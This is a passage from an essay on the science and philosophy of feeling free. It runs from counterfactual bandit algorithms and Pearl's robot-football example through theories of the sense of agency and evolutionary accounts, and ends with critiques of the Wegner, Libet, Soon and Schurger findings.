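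The gambler can even work out the advantage of switching machines without trying it. Half of the people the inspectors sent to machine 2 would have chosen it anyway, and gamblers who choose it win 15 per cent of the time. The whole group won 30 per cent, so the other half, who had wanted machine 1, must have won 45 per cent. That figure answers a counterfactual question: how likely would I be to win if I played machine 2, given that I am about to play machine 1?

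Bareinboim and colleagues compared three programs in simulations of 1,000 plays each, repeated 1,000 times. They measured each program's "regret", the expected number of wins it loses by not always choosing the better machine.

| Program | Regret in the greedy casino | Regret in a second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its intention | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Uses its intention as information | 11.03 | 13.39 |
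| Also starts from records of other gamblers | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first result is close to what we would expect, since a program that wins 30 per cent of the time instead of 45 wins 150 fewer times in 1,000 plays. In the second casino, gamblers who choose for themselves do better on machine 1, but gamblers assigned at random do slightly better on machine 2. Someone who only watched the gamblers would therefore pick machine 1, while someone who ran an experiment would pick machine 2. The best policy is again to play whichever machine one didn't intend to play.

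Some intuitions are better than the gamblers'. A footballer might feel an urge to shoot because she has noticed the goalkeeper's position without being aware of it. If the urge came exactly when he was off his line, following it would work as well as looking, and would give her a 0.52 chance of scoring. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy that takes an intention into account is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, since an agent can disregard an intention it finds useless. The two policies are equally good when nothing hidden affects both the intention and the result.

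This seems to conflict with a rhyme in Pearl's slides, which warns people never to use the evidence an act provides about its motives when deciding whether to do it. But the gambler uses only his first inclination as evidence, because he sees it as an effect of hidden causes, and he treats his final choice as up to him. If he then switches to machine 2, his new intention to play it gives him no reason to switch back, because the figures apply only to intentions that come from drink and lights, and this one comes from the figures.

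Of the examples connected with Pearl's proposal, this is the one in which an agent most clearly benefits from representing its own choice as still open. The gambler has to notice what he is about to do while he can still do something else, which is close to the experience of open options. But the benefit may be less unusual than it looks. One reviewer of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* for the machine-learning conference NIPS objected that the problem is "just" an ordinary one in which a program receives useful information before it chooses, in this case its own intention. The researchers largely agreed, but replied that nobody had previously distinguished intended from actual actions in this kind of problem, and that doing so lets a program learn from records of what other people chose.

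Another objection is that machines may have little to learn from their own intentions. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) points out that a program's interface defines its possible inputs, and therefore what can cause its outputs. Unlike the drunk gambler, a learner with access to the program that makes the initial choice probably knows what causes that choice. Similarly, a gambler who knew both that he was drunk and that the machine was blinking would learn nothing new from his preference for machine 1.

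This is convincing for a simple program that can use all its inputs, but less so for a robot whose parts share only some of their information. A fast visual system might favour a shot because of something in the camera image, but send the planning system only the recommendation "shoot". The planner could learn from experience when to rely on that recommendation, much as the footballer might learn when to trust an urge.

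### Regret without feeling, and talk without understanding

None of the calculations above requires a feeling. A spreadsheet can calculate that a shot would have scored with probability 0.35, and the program that consults its intention stores one extra number before each play. A robot could go through the same steps after every failed attack, send its teammates the message "You should have looked", and adjust its own play when it received the same message. Pearl's proposal explains why such a robot would need a model of its own decisions, but not why having the model would feel like anything or why the robot would play worse without that feeling.

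Pearl might answer that there is nothing more to explain. In another clip from the AI Podcast, he said AI researchers will solve the problem of free will by building a machine that acts as though it has free will and treats other machines as though they have it too. Nobody could tell it apart from a machine that really had free will. He added that "faking it is having it", and compared this with Turing's test for intelligence, in which a machine counts as thinking if it answers questions well enough.

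This reply works well for abilities, since a program that "fakes" being good at chess by beating strong players is good at chess. But Pearl's original claim was about a sensation, and an actor can scream convincingly without being in pain. If the sense of free will is an experience, it seems more like pain than like skill at chess, and good behaviour would at best be evidence of it. Someone who thinks, as McCarthy did, that the sensation consists of a report of one's choices could side with Pearl, but would need an argument for treating the sensation and the report as the same.

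The behaviour Pearl chose is now weaker evidence than it was, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including match reports and arguments about who should have passed. A robot with such a model could complain about its teammates in its first match, before it had learned anything from playing football. The mathematical result about the three levels doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what a system can work out from data about events, and human writing also contains people's causal and counterfactual judgements.

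Pearl's 2012 lecture contains a possible answer. He was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a machine that answers questions in Chinese by looking them up in a rule book, and argued that it wouldn't understand Chinese. Pearl objected that no such book could exist, because there are too many possible questions. For a story like the one about the sprinkler but with ten yes-or-no variables, he estimated that the book would need about a thousand entries for what one might see. Including actions multiplies that by a thousand, and including counterfactuals multiplies it by a thousand again, for a total of about a billion. A machine can answer so many questions only by using the constraints that causes and effects place on the answers, and Pearl thinks that understanding consists of using those constraints.

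This argument has some force against the idea that a robot is only repeating what it has read, as long as its remarks fit situations nobody has described to it. We could change how often the goalkeeper leaves his line, or how long it takes to look, and check whether the robot still said "You should have looked" when looking was no longer worthwhile. A robot that passed many such tests would very probably have a working model of what causes goals. That would show it understood football in Pearl's sense, but a machine could answer all billion questions about the pavement without anyone supposing it felt free.

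Pearl asks in his slides whether people could do without the illusion of free will. One could test this by comparing two robot football teams, one that had the illusion and one that exchanged the same complaints without it. Pearl says nobody could tell machines with free will from machines without it. If the same were true of these teams, they would have to play equally well, and the illusion would not improve their play.

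## The view that feeling free evolved for self-control and life in groups

Pearl assumed that evolution gave people the sense of free will because it was useful. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have suggested several uses, including controlling one's own body, following rules and accepting blame. Most of their arguments explain why people need to choose well and recognise their own actions, but it is harder to explain why natural selection would also have favoured a feeling of freedom.

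### Recognising one's own movements

When the footballer turns her head to look for a teammate, the whole pitch sweeps across her eyes, yet it doesn't seem to her that the pitch has moved. The comparator model, the best-known theory of the sense of agency, explains this by supposing that her brain predicts the effects of its own commands. It sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict what she will see and feel. It then compares the prediction with what her senses report:

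- predicted sensation = f(command, current state of the body)
- error = |actual sensation − predicted sensation|

Here f is what the brain has learned about how commands lead to sensations. She feels that she made the movement herself if the error is small, and that something happened to her if it is large. Sensations that match the prediction also feel weaker, according to *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue*, which is probably why it is hard to tickle oneself.

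In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, the neurobiologist Brembs (2010) describes a classic experiment on this kind of prediction. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt put hoverflies on a platform inside a striped cylinder. When the cylinder turned, the flies turned with it. When the flies turned on their own, the stripes swept across their eyes in much the same way, but the flies did not react. The researchers then glued the flies' heads on upside down, which swapped the left and right eyes. The flies ran in circles whenever they started to walk, so they can't simply have been ignoring what they saw while they moved.

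The formula explains the circles. Suppose a fly turns 10 degrees to the left. It expects the stripes to move 10 degrees to the right, and normally they do, so the error is zero. With its head upside down, the fly sees the stripes move 10 degrees to the left, and the error is 20 degrees. It reacts as if the world were turning left and turns further left to follow it, which increases the error.

Animals also need to recognise their own movements to learn from them. In experiments that Brembs reviews, a fruit fly hangs from a tether and a beam heats it whenever it tries to turn left. At first the fly can't know that its turning causes the heat, so it has to try different movements and register which ones change the temperature. A fly that attributed every temperature change to its own movements would learn to avoid whatever it was doing when the sun came out.

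The comparator model is less useful for explaining the experience of open options. A footballer who passes by reflex feels her leg move just as her brain predicted, even if she never felt that she could shoot instead. Verschure also cites evidence that people feel more agency when they could have done something else, even though having an alternative doesn't make a movement match the brain's prediction any better.

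A rival theory, cue integration, can explain this more easily. On this theory, the brain combines several clues about who caused an event, including its own predictions, the person's intentions and what else was going on, and gives most weight to the most reliable ones. In one experiment, people pulled on a resistance band while doing an unrelated task. The harder they pulled, the closer in time their actions and the effects seemed, which researchers treat as an indirect sign of the sense of agency. Effort might be a clue that one is acting, even when it doesn't improve any prediction. But in other experiments effort weakened the sense of agency, perhaps because people had not expected the task to be so hard. The two theories are compatible if the comparator's error is one of the clues.

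People with functional movement disorders may have a tremor that looks voluntary and disappears when something distracts them, but they experience it as involuntary. Their brains also weaken the sensations of their own movements less than usual, as we would expect from the comparator model. Yet when researchers ask them directly what they caused, their answers are fairly normal. So the immediate feeling of agency can change while people's ability to judge what they have done stays mostly intact.

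### Avoiding harm and following rules

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that freedom grew out of the ability to avoid things. A bacterium can swim away from a poison it has already met, but a person can foresee a danger years ahead. The ability to avoid things can exist in a deterministic world, because what happens there can still depend on what an agent does.

People can also avoid things in very flexible ways. Suppose the footballer is standing in a defensive wall and the free kick comes straight at her face. Most animals would duck, but she may stay where she is because ducking would let the ball into the goal.

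Dennett thought that language added to this by letting people ask one another what they were doing and why. Someone who expects such questions has to keep track of her plans in a form she can report, and she may start to choose with her answer in mind. This gives people a reason to represent themselves as the ones who decide, which is part of the sense of free will.

Verschure objects that Dennett relies on random or seemingly random processes to produce options, which reintroduces luck. The objection seems weaker if the randomness affects only which options come to mind. If the footballer happens to think of chipping the goalkeeper, she can still reject the idea for good reasons. Brembs lists Dennett among a long line of thinkers, going back to William James, who divided choice into two stages, generating options and then selecting among them.

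The social psychologist Roy Baumeister gives more weight to rules. In *Free Will in Scientific Psychology* (2008), he argued that people evolved a new way of controlling their actions because they live in cultures. Many animals live in groups, but people also have laws, money and promises, and they gain a great deal from these if they can follow the rules. A footballer may want to kick the defender who fouled her. If she does, the referee will send her off, and if she keeps doing it, eventually nobody will pick her.

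Baumeister also thought that self-control draws on a limited supply of energy, which would explain why people often fail to use it. In 2016, more than 20 laboratories repeated one of the experiments behind this idea, with about 2,000 people, and found an effect close to zero. His evolutionary argument doesn't depend on this idea, because self-control could help people follow rules whether or not it tires them.

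Feeling free might help people control themselves. A player who feels she could either kick the defender or walk away may try harder to restrain herself than one who feels she can't help it. But experiments would have to show this before it could explain how the feeling evolved.

### Learning to feel responsible

The psychologist Chris Frith thinks that people acquire much of the feeling of being free from one another. In *The psychology of volition* (2013), he argues that talking about our actions helps create our experience of agency and responsibility, because these conversations usually turn to what would have happened if we had acted differently. He finds an early version of this idea in Epicurus, who suggested that we come to see ourselves as causes by noticing that people praise and blame us. Frith thinks that only humans have this experience, and only from the age of about five. He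 doubts that animals and infants have a rich experience of choosing that they can't report.

Pearl thought that "You should have shot!" would make sense only to a player who already had a sensation of free will. If Frith is right, people acquire that sensation partly by hearing such remarks throughout childhood.

Regret develops even later, at about nine, and damage to the frontal lobes impairs it, according to *Volition and the Brain*, which Frith wrote with the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard. Someone who regrets a choice thinks she could have chosen otherwise and is therefore responsible for the bad result. Frith and Haggard accept that this thought may be an illusion, but they think holding people responsible helps to keep societies together. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* similarly argues that when people accept that they are answerable for their behaviour, a group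 can use rewards and punishments to manage it.

Frith and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger even say that people acquire the sense of agency "through cultural learning", in a passage quoted in *Dynamical Relations in the Self-Pattern*. This can't be true of everything called the sense of agency, because a hoverfly can tell its own movements from the cylinder's without being taught, and babies discover for themselves that they can shake a rattle. Frith's proposal is more plausible for the reflective part of the experience, in which a person thinks of herself as someone who could have acted differently.

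The ages alone don't show that children learn this from other people, since traits that aren't learned, such as adult teeth, also start to appear at about six. Comparing societies that praise and blame people in different ways would be more informative. Verschure cites research which found that people in different cultures have much the same everyday idea of free will. Either most cultures teach the same lesson or the idea doesn't depend much on teaching. But that research concerned people's idea of free will, and their experience of it might vary more.

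If people learn the feeling, it may be like reading, a recent skill that uses eyes, memory and language but that natural selection never favoured.

### Verschure's six capacities

Verschure, a neuroscientist, begins the account much earlier, about 540 million years ago, when many new kinds of animal appeared and began to hunt one another. Animals that had mainly dealt with the physical world then also had to deal with other animals, whose intentions they couldn't see and which would react to what they did. Later, animals that lived in groups had to work out who could be trusted and what the others expected of them.

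Nobody could do this by calculating the best response to everything others might do. In *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, Verschure (2026) points out that even for two agents with incomplete information, the computation needed to find a good joint plan can grow too fast for any computer. He thinks animals evolved the shortcut of assuming that others have intentions and interpreting their movements accordingly. Human infants do this by nine months. They react differently to an adult who teases them by holding back a toy than to one who tries to hand it over but drops it, even though they get no toy either way.

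In Verschure's account, animals first used this ability on others, and some of them later turned it on themselves. The footballer can think of herself as wanting to score because her ancestors needed to know what their rivals wanted. He argues that living among such agents takes six capacities, which together make up what he calls responsible autonomy. The footballer might show them like this:

| Capacity | Example | What happens without it |
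|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | She imagines a shot while she is still dribbling. | She only reacts to what is in front of her. |
| Endogenous drive | She chases the ball because she wants to win, and slows down because she is exhausted. | She has only the goals that others give her. |
| Leeway | She thinks of a pass, a shot and a chip that she has never tried. | She only ever thinks of one thing to do. |
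| Normative self-governance | She doesn't kick the defender, because she thinks it would be wrong. | She acts on whichever impulse is strongest. |
| Diachronic integrity | She has promised to stay back and defend, and she does so even when she sees a chance to attack. | She drops her plans as soon as something distracts her. |
| Experiential ownership | She recognises the intercepted pass as something she did. | She acts, but can't tell which actions are hers. |

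Verschure's example is Noor Inayat Khan, a wireless operator for the British in occupied Paris. In the summer of 1943, after the resistance network she worked with was destroyed, she turned down an offer to get her out and stayed to keep its last radio link open. The Germans later shot her at Dachau. In Verschure's model, a conflict such as the one between her values and her fear raises the standard that an option has to meet before she acts on it, but leaves the option open. Her own survival always keeps some weight in the model, so she took into account what she would be sacrificing.

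Verschure includes ownership because people can rarely check an action against a rule while they are performing it. They judge it afterwards and use the judgement next time. This works only if they connect the judgement with the right decision. If the footballer thinks that the wind spoiled her pass, she has no reason to change anything when told "You should have looked." Verschure predicts that ownership and self-governance can fail separately. People with an anarchic hand still care about rules, although the hand grasps things without their meaning it to. Psychopaths know what they have done, but give little weight to rules or to other people's needs.

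His formula for ownership extends the comparator model. It uses two errors. The control error is the mismatch between predicted and actual sensations, and the intention error is the difference between how close the agent expected to be to her goal and how close she is. Each error has a tolerance, based on how much the agent's results usually vary. An error within its tolerance gets a score of 1, and a larger error gets the tolerance divided by the error. Then:

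ownership = (1 − k) × intention score + k × control score

Here k is 1 divided by the number of steps left to the goal. Suppose the footballer's foot slips and the control error is twice its tolerance, but everything else goes to plan. Her control score is 0.5 and her intention score is 1. If she is four steps from the goal, k is 0.25 and her ownership is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.88. If she is one step away, k is 1 and her ownership is only 0.5.

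An agent can also predict both errors before she acts, so she can own a shot that she is only considering. The ordinary comparator model can't easily allow for this, because it needs an actual sensation to make its comparison. But Verschure's formula may give the wrong answer when things go badly. If a defender intercepts the footballer's pass, she ends up further from her goal than she expected, which could lower her ownership of the pass just when she most needs to learn from it. Verschure could reply that interceptions are common, so the error is probably within the footballer's tolerance. This reply would not cover rare disasters, for which people often blame themselves most.

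Verschure deliberately doesn't say what ownership feels like, whereas the psychologist Daniel Wegner described the feeling of having willed an action as an emotion that marks the action as one's own. Verschure also says that nobody has yet tested any animal or machine for all six capacities together, so the claim that responsible agents need exactly these six remains a hypothesis.

### Selection for a feeling

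The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to show how natural selection can spread a trait that does nothing. The toy is a tube of balls with several layers of holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls get all the way down. These balls happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but for their size.

The feeling of freedom, like the colour, might accompany a useful trait without being useful itself. Suppose we score people on how well they choose and how free they feel, using scales with the same spread, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.8. Suppose also that each extra point for choosing well brings 10 per cent more surviving children, while feeling free has no effect. People who score one point higher on feeling free will, on average, score 0.8 points higher on choosing well, so they will have about 8 per cent more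 surviving children. A biologist who measured only the feeling would wrongly conclude that it was useful.

To separate the effects of feeling free from those of choosing well, researchers would have to compare people who choose equally well but differ in how free they feel. They would need to show that this difference is partly inherited, that it changes what people do, and that the change leads to more surviving children. Nobody can collect such evidence about our distant ancestors. Researchers could test the first two points in people today, and if neither held, it would be hard to maintain that the feeling had evolved for a purpose.

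The biologist Thurston Lacalli argues that natural selection can shape a conscious experience only if the experience is linked to behaviour. Lacalli (2023), in *Consciousness and its hard problems*, adds that individuals in each generation may have to learn to control their behaviour consciously, which would fit Frith's view. But a link to behaviour may not be enough for selection to shape how an experience feels. In *Mental causation*, Lacalli (2024) imagines two nerve pathways that produce the same reflex, one of which also creates an electric field that affects nearby neurons. If the field makes the reflex work better, selection will strengthen that pathway over many generations until the other hardly matters. If the animal feels the field, the feeling belongs to a process that selection favoured, but the animal can't use it to change what it does, and the reflex would work just as well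 if the field felt completely different.

### Variable behaviour in flies

Brembs's work on flies is the clearest case of an evolved ability that seems to need no feeling. Animals that always react the same way are easy to catch. The tentacled snake startles a fish on one side, and the fish darts away into the snake's mouth. Cockroaches do better because they run from a puff of air at an angle a predator can't predict exactly.

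Fruit flies vary their behaviour even when nothing around them changes. When tethered, they keep turning left and right, and the timing of their turns doesn't look like random noise. *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* attributes the pattern to a small number of unstable processes in the fly's brain, which may have evolved to make its behaviour hard to predict. In the 1960s, the geneticist Seymour Benzer noticed that only some of the flies in a tube ran towards a light. When he separated the runners from the others and tested both groups again, the same percentage ran in each.

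Brembs concludes that free will is a biological trait that animals have to different degrees, and that it doesn't require consciousness. He can't prove that flies feel nothing, but he also gives the simpler example of a leech's nervous system, which researchers can remove and keep alive. Few people would say that this isolated nervous system feels free, yet when researchers repeatedly give it the same electrical stimulus, it sometimes produces the signals for swimming and sometimes those for crawling.

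Chance may not be necessary either. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots that explore in ways an observer can't decipher, even though their control rule is deterministic.

Brembs suggests that we feel free partly because we can vary our behaviour, and that we come to feel in control by willing things and then doing them. But if flies and robots can vary their behaviour without feeling free, people must have something more. They might, for instance, notice that they have acted differently in similar situations.

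### Just-so stories

In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin accused biologists of telling "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales about how animals got features such as the leopard's spots. They argued that a biologist can nearly always think of a use for a trait, and can think of another if the first explanation fails. Explanations of why the sense of free will evolved seem vulnerable to this criticism. The sense might have evolved to help people learn, control themselves, give reasons or accept blame, and each of these explanations fits the fact that people have it.

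Defenders of evolutionary explanations reply that good ones also make new predictions. For example, if people evolved self-control in order to live in groups, we might expect more of it in animals that live in larger groups. Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, tested 36 species. In one task, an animal had to resist reaching straight for food inside a transparent tube and go round to the open end instead. Species with larger brains did better. Among primates, a more varied diet also went with better scores, but living in larger groups did not. This counts somewhat against the social accounts, although the tube task is very different from the self-control people use in social life, such as keeping a promise.

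Such tests can measure animals' abilities but not whether they feel free, because animals can't tell us whether their options seem open. So we currently have no way to check the accounts' different predictions about which animals have the feeling. The comparator model could apply to almost anything that moves, while Frith restricts the feeling to people over about five.

William James pointed out that harmful things usually hurt and beneficial things are usually pleasant. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, he argued, this would be a strange coincidence, because being burned might just as well have felt delightful. Someone could argue similarly that feeling free must help people decide, because they feel free when they make decisions and not when they sneeze. But a by-product can also appear at exactly the right times, as the sound of a heartbeat does whenever the heart pumps blood. James's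 argument works better for pain, because its unpleasantness seems so well suited to making us pull away.

The sense of free will might be suited to its job in a similar way if it encouraged people to keep thinking. Someone who felt her choice was already made might stop looking for better options. Studying people with depersonalisation disorder could partly test this. They often say they feel like robots, with no control over what they say or do, although they know they are in control. If they gave up on decisions sooner than other people who were equally anxious or depressed and equally good at reasoning, that would be some evidence that the feeling helps.

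## The view that feeling free plays no part in causing action

People with depersonalisation disorder can act much as usual while feeling that they have no control. Daniel Wegner thought that an action and the feeling of having willed it can each occur without the other because separate processes in the brain produce them. On his view, a footballer's feeling that she made a pass is something her mind infers about the pass, not one of its causes.

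### When a thought seems to cause an action

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley imagine someone looking at a tree on a windless day. She thinks a particular branch is about to move, and it does. When this happens again, she starts to feel that she is moving it. Wegner and Wheatley argue that people judge the movements of their own arms and legs in much the same way. They think of a movement, the movement follows, and they conclude that the thought caused it.

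According to the theory, a thought seems to cause an action if it comes just before the action, matches it and is the only obvious cause. If a woman thought of tipping soup over her boss's head, forgot the idea and then did it days later at a dinner party, she would not feel that she had willed it, because the thought came too early. Dowsers search for water with a forked stick, which small movements of the wrists can turn in unpredictable ways. The stick seems to move by itself because its movements don't match anything the dowsers had in mind.

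Wegner and a colleague showed that people may partly credit their own actions to someone else when that person seems to be a possible cause. They asked students to answer easy questions on behalf of a partner, whose fingers rested on theirs, by trying to sense which key the partner wanted to press. The partner was working for the researchers and heard no questions. The students answered 87 per cent correctly, so the knowledge must have been their own, but they gave the partner 37 per cent of the credit.

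Unlike the comparator model, this theory does not depend on predictions of how a movement will feel, so it implies that people could feel they had done something that somebody else did.

Wegner and Wheatley tested this with 51 students. Each student sat opposite a helper posing as another participant. Both put their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor over a photograph of about 50 toys from the children's book *I Spy*. They stopped every 30 seconds or so, and the student rated each stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). The student also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction.

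On four occasions the helper secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard the word "swan" 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, reports an average rating of 44 when the word came 30 seconds before the stop and 60 when it came 5 seconds before. When the helper let the students stop wherever they liked, the average was 56. So a well-timed word made students feel they had intended a forced stop about as much as they felt they had intended their own.

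The word alone doesn't seem to have led the students to the toy. When they were free to stop anywhere, they stopped on average 7.6 centimetres from a toy they had just heard named, compared with 7.8 centimetres when the word named something that wasn't in the picture.

The result is fragile, though. The helper could not always force the stop, so each of the four timings rests on only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students gave usable answers for all four. The students were also moving the board themselves. A student who had just heard "swan" and was looking for the swan with her fingers on the board could reasonably think she helped stop the cursor there. She may have overestimated her share in a joint action, which is a smaller mistake than feeling she did something she took no part in.

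A later study by Wegner and two colleagues avoided this problem. People sat in front of a mirror with their arms at their sides, while somebody behind them put gloved hands through the armholes of their smock. Some heard instructions such as "wave hello with your right hand" as the hands carried them out. Those people rated their control over the arms higher than people who heard nothing did (3.00 compared with 2.05 on a seven-point scale), but still below the midpoint.

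Shepherd compares these mistakes to visual illusions, which don't show that vision is usually wrong. He thinks very little supports the view that the experience of acting is systematically illusory. Wegner's theory now survives mostly as part of theories that combine several clues, one of which can be a thought that comes at the right moment. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a review, says "a few" studies support Wegner's theory, and *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* argues that inference alone can't explain why prediction errors change the sense of agency.

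Wegner still thought the feeling was useful. He called it an "authorship emotion" that helps a person tell whether she switched on a light or it came on by itself, and remember which happened. He thought such memories gradually teach people what they can and can't do, and make guilt and pride possible.

He compared the feeling to a ship's compass, which does not steer the ship. But the compass does affect the ship's course when a pilot reads it and turns away from the rocks. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that the feeling doesn't cause the action it is about, and the feeling could still help cause later actions.

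### Brain activity before the decision

Wegner and Wheatley considered Libet's experiments perhaps the most compelling evidence that conscious intentions don't start actions. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues reported results from five students, who watched a spot of light circle a dial once every 2.56 seconds. Electrodes on their scalps recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that builds up before voluntary movements. The researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time.

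When the students had not planned when to move, the signal began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but they reported first wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. The signal preceded the reported wish by about 350 milliseconds on average, and by at least about 150. This gap was about 800 milliseconds in sessions where they had planned some of their movements. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to act.

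The readiness potential can show that a movement is coming, but Libet's students had no choice about which movement to make. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues had people choose between a left and a right button while lying in a brain scanner. The letter on a screen changed every half second, and people reported which letter they saw when they decided. A computer program learned to recognise patterns of brain activity for each choice. Two regions, one at the front of the brain and one towards the back, contained information about the choice 7 seconds before people were aware of making it. The scanner registers brain activity with a delay, so the information may have been there up to 10 seconds before they were aware.

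The predictions were correct no more than about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So when early activity predicted the left button, people still pressed the right one about four times in ten. In a later experiment by Soon's group, which Shepherd describes, people chose whether to add or subtract numbers. The program predicted their choice up to four seconds ahead with 59.5 per cent accuracy.

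Better scanners may improve these figures. For now, the early activity could be a slight leaning towards one option, which other factors can still outweigh. A footballer who has just lost the ball with a pass might lean towards shooting before she knows where the goalkeeper is. In a press release on the German news service idw, Soon's co-author John-Dylan Haynes and his colleagues said they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether it can still reverse a decision that these regions have prepared.

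In 1992, Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate one side of the brain's motor area while people chose which index finger to move. People tended to move the finger on the side opposite the stimulation, especially when they responded quickly, yet they still felt that they were choosing. Wegner and Wheatley point out that the researchers did not describe in detail how they assessed this feeling.

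This shows that people can be unaware of something that influences their choice. The choice may still have had an effect, because the pulse might have worked by changing which finger they chose. A supermarket that puts chocolate by the till also influences people without their noticing, but they still buy the chocolate because they decide to.

### Is the early signal a decision?

In his argument, Libet assumes that the readiness potential shows the brain preparing a particular movement. In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues suggested that much of the signal could instead come from averaging random brain activity.

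Suppose a player waiting to take a free kick keeps tossing a fair coin. She adds one to her total for heads, subtracts one for tails, and kicks as soon as the total reaches 3. If we record many kicks, the total is always 2 one toss before the kick and 1 two tosses before. Three tosses before, it is either 0 or 2, more often 0. The average total rises before the kick, as if something had been preparing it. But when the total is 1, she kicks two tosses later only one time in four. The rise appears because we looked only at sequences of tosses that ended in a kick.

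In Schurger's model, brain activity rises and falls at random while some of it constantly drains away, and a movement starts when the activity crosses a threshold. Researchers who line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average them will find a slow build-up, even though similar activity at other times led to no movement. On this account, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold. This happens at about the time people say they decided, so their reports may be roughly right.

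The model fits Libet's task well, because his students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. It doesn't explain Soon's results, which don't depend on the readiness potential.

Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential reflects. In *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement*, 28 people bent their elbows against different loads, and the signal was larger before they moved a heavier load. This suggests that it partly reflects preparation for the movement, although noise could still determine when the movement starts.

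An experiment on breathing is harder to reconcile with Schurger's model. People seemed more likely to start a movement while breathing out, so less random brain activity should have been needed to trigger those movements, and the readiness potential before them should have been smaller. *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase* reports that it wasn't. The result is equally hard to reconcile with a rival model, in which people tend to start moving at a particular point in the brain's slow rhythms. The effect may have been too small to detect.

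### Free will as a superstition

Wegner's theory leaves open how people come to make the mistake so regularly. In *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026) propose that people learn to make it, much as pigeons learned superstitions in the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiment. Skinner fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they did. Each bird began to repeat whatever it happened to have been doing just before the food arrived, such as turning in circles or pushing its head into a corner of the cage.

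The proposal for people has four steps:

1. What a person senses and remembers leads to activity in the areas of the brain that prepare movements, and this activity causes the movement.
2. The same activity carries a prediction of what the body is about to do.
3. The body moves and the senses confirm the prediction. This is rewarding, and brain circuits that use the chemical dopamine strengthen the link.
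4. Because the prediction and the movement occur together again and again, the person comes to experience the prediction as a free decision that produced the movement.

Kansala and colleagues compare the decision to lightning. The flash comes before the thunder but doesn't cause it, because an electrical discharge causes both.

They expect researchers to predict decisions earlier as methods improve, perhaps minutes ahead, and from activity in more of the brain. But anyone who thinks that choices have causes could expect the same. They also expect the feeling to change when illness, drugs or altered feedback disrupts the link between predictions and movements. This second prediction would be a better test of their view, although the comparator model makes a similar one. They add that a conscious AI system might learn the same illusion if it predicted its own actions and received feedback on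 them.

The paper reports no new experiment, and some of the evidence it cites is hard to reconcile. People with schizophrenia hold more superstitious beliefs than healthy people, and Kansala and colleagues connect this with dopamine. If the feeling of free will is another such superstition, we might expect these patients to feel especially free. Yet those with more severe delusions and hallucinations report feeling less free. Kansala and colleagues could say that the illness also disrupts the predictions, but they would then need to explain in advance which effect should be stronger.

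The comparison with pigeons has a deeper problem. We know the birds were wrong because the food would have come whatever they did. To show that people are wrong in the same way, researchers would need to show that people's movements would happen without their decisions. According to the proposal, activity in the brain's movement areas causes the movement, so a person who learns to connect that activity with the movement has learned something true. She could be mistaken only in thinking that the conscious part of the activity makes a difference.

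Conscious decisions could cause actions even if determinism is true. In a deterministic world, a footballer's conscious decision could still be one of the steps that lead to her pass. Kansala and colleagues assume determinism without arguing for it, and they accept that their model is unnecessary if conscious decisions do cause actions.

Their account also explains only part of the sense of free will. They write that people feel free because they "know exactly what they'll do next". This might explain why the footballer feels that the pass was her own doing, but it doesn't explain why she feels, while still choosing, that she could also shoot. Wegner's theory has the same gap, since it covers her thought of the action she takes but not the one she rejects.

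### What a late feeling could still do

Kansala and colleagues infer that the feeling probably has no causal effect on actions, because it comes after brain activity that predicts them. The timing supports a narrower conclusion. If one of Libet's students first wanted to move 200 milliseconds before moving, the wish can't have started a signal that began 350 milliseconds earlier, but it could have affected what happened next. The philosopher Alfred Mele, whose work Shepherd discusses, argues from studies of reaction times that 200 milliseconds is long enough for an intention to form and start a movement.

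Libet's students also sometimes reported urges to move that they didn't act on. Han-Gue Jo and colleagues asked an experienced meditator to notice each urge and then wait as long as possible before moving. The readiness potential appeared before the urge, but the meditator could delay moving for up to three seconds. The study tested only one person, but it suggests that the readiness potential can precede an urge without making the movement inevitable.

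*The performance of mind* points out that, well before the signal began, the students had already consciously decided to move at some point. Only their awareness of exactly when came late. Similarly, the footballer may decide during the first half to shoot the next time she has space. If she then shoots without thinking about it, a recording of the last half second would miss the earlier decision that led to the shot.

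A feeling that comes too late to cause one action may still affect later ones. Someone who touches a hot pan pulls her hand away before it hurts. The pain didn't cause her to pull away, but it may make her use a cloth next time. The sense of ownership has a similar role in Verschure's account. The footballer's feeling that she chose the pass can't alter that pass, but it could lead her to look for the goalkeeper in the next attack.

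Kansala and colleagues think it quite likely that a strong experience of free will helps animals that live in groups to survive and reproduce. The experience couldn't help in this way if it never affected what an animal did, so they seem to have to accept that it sometimes does.

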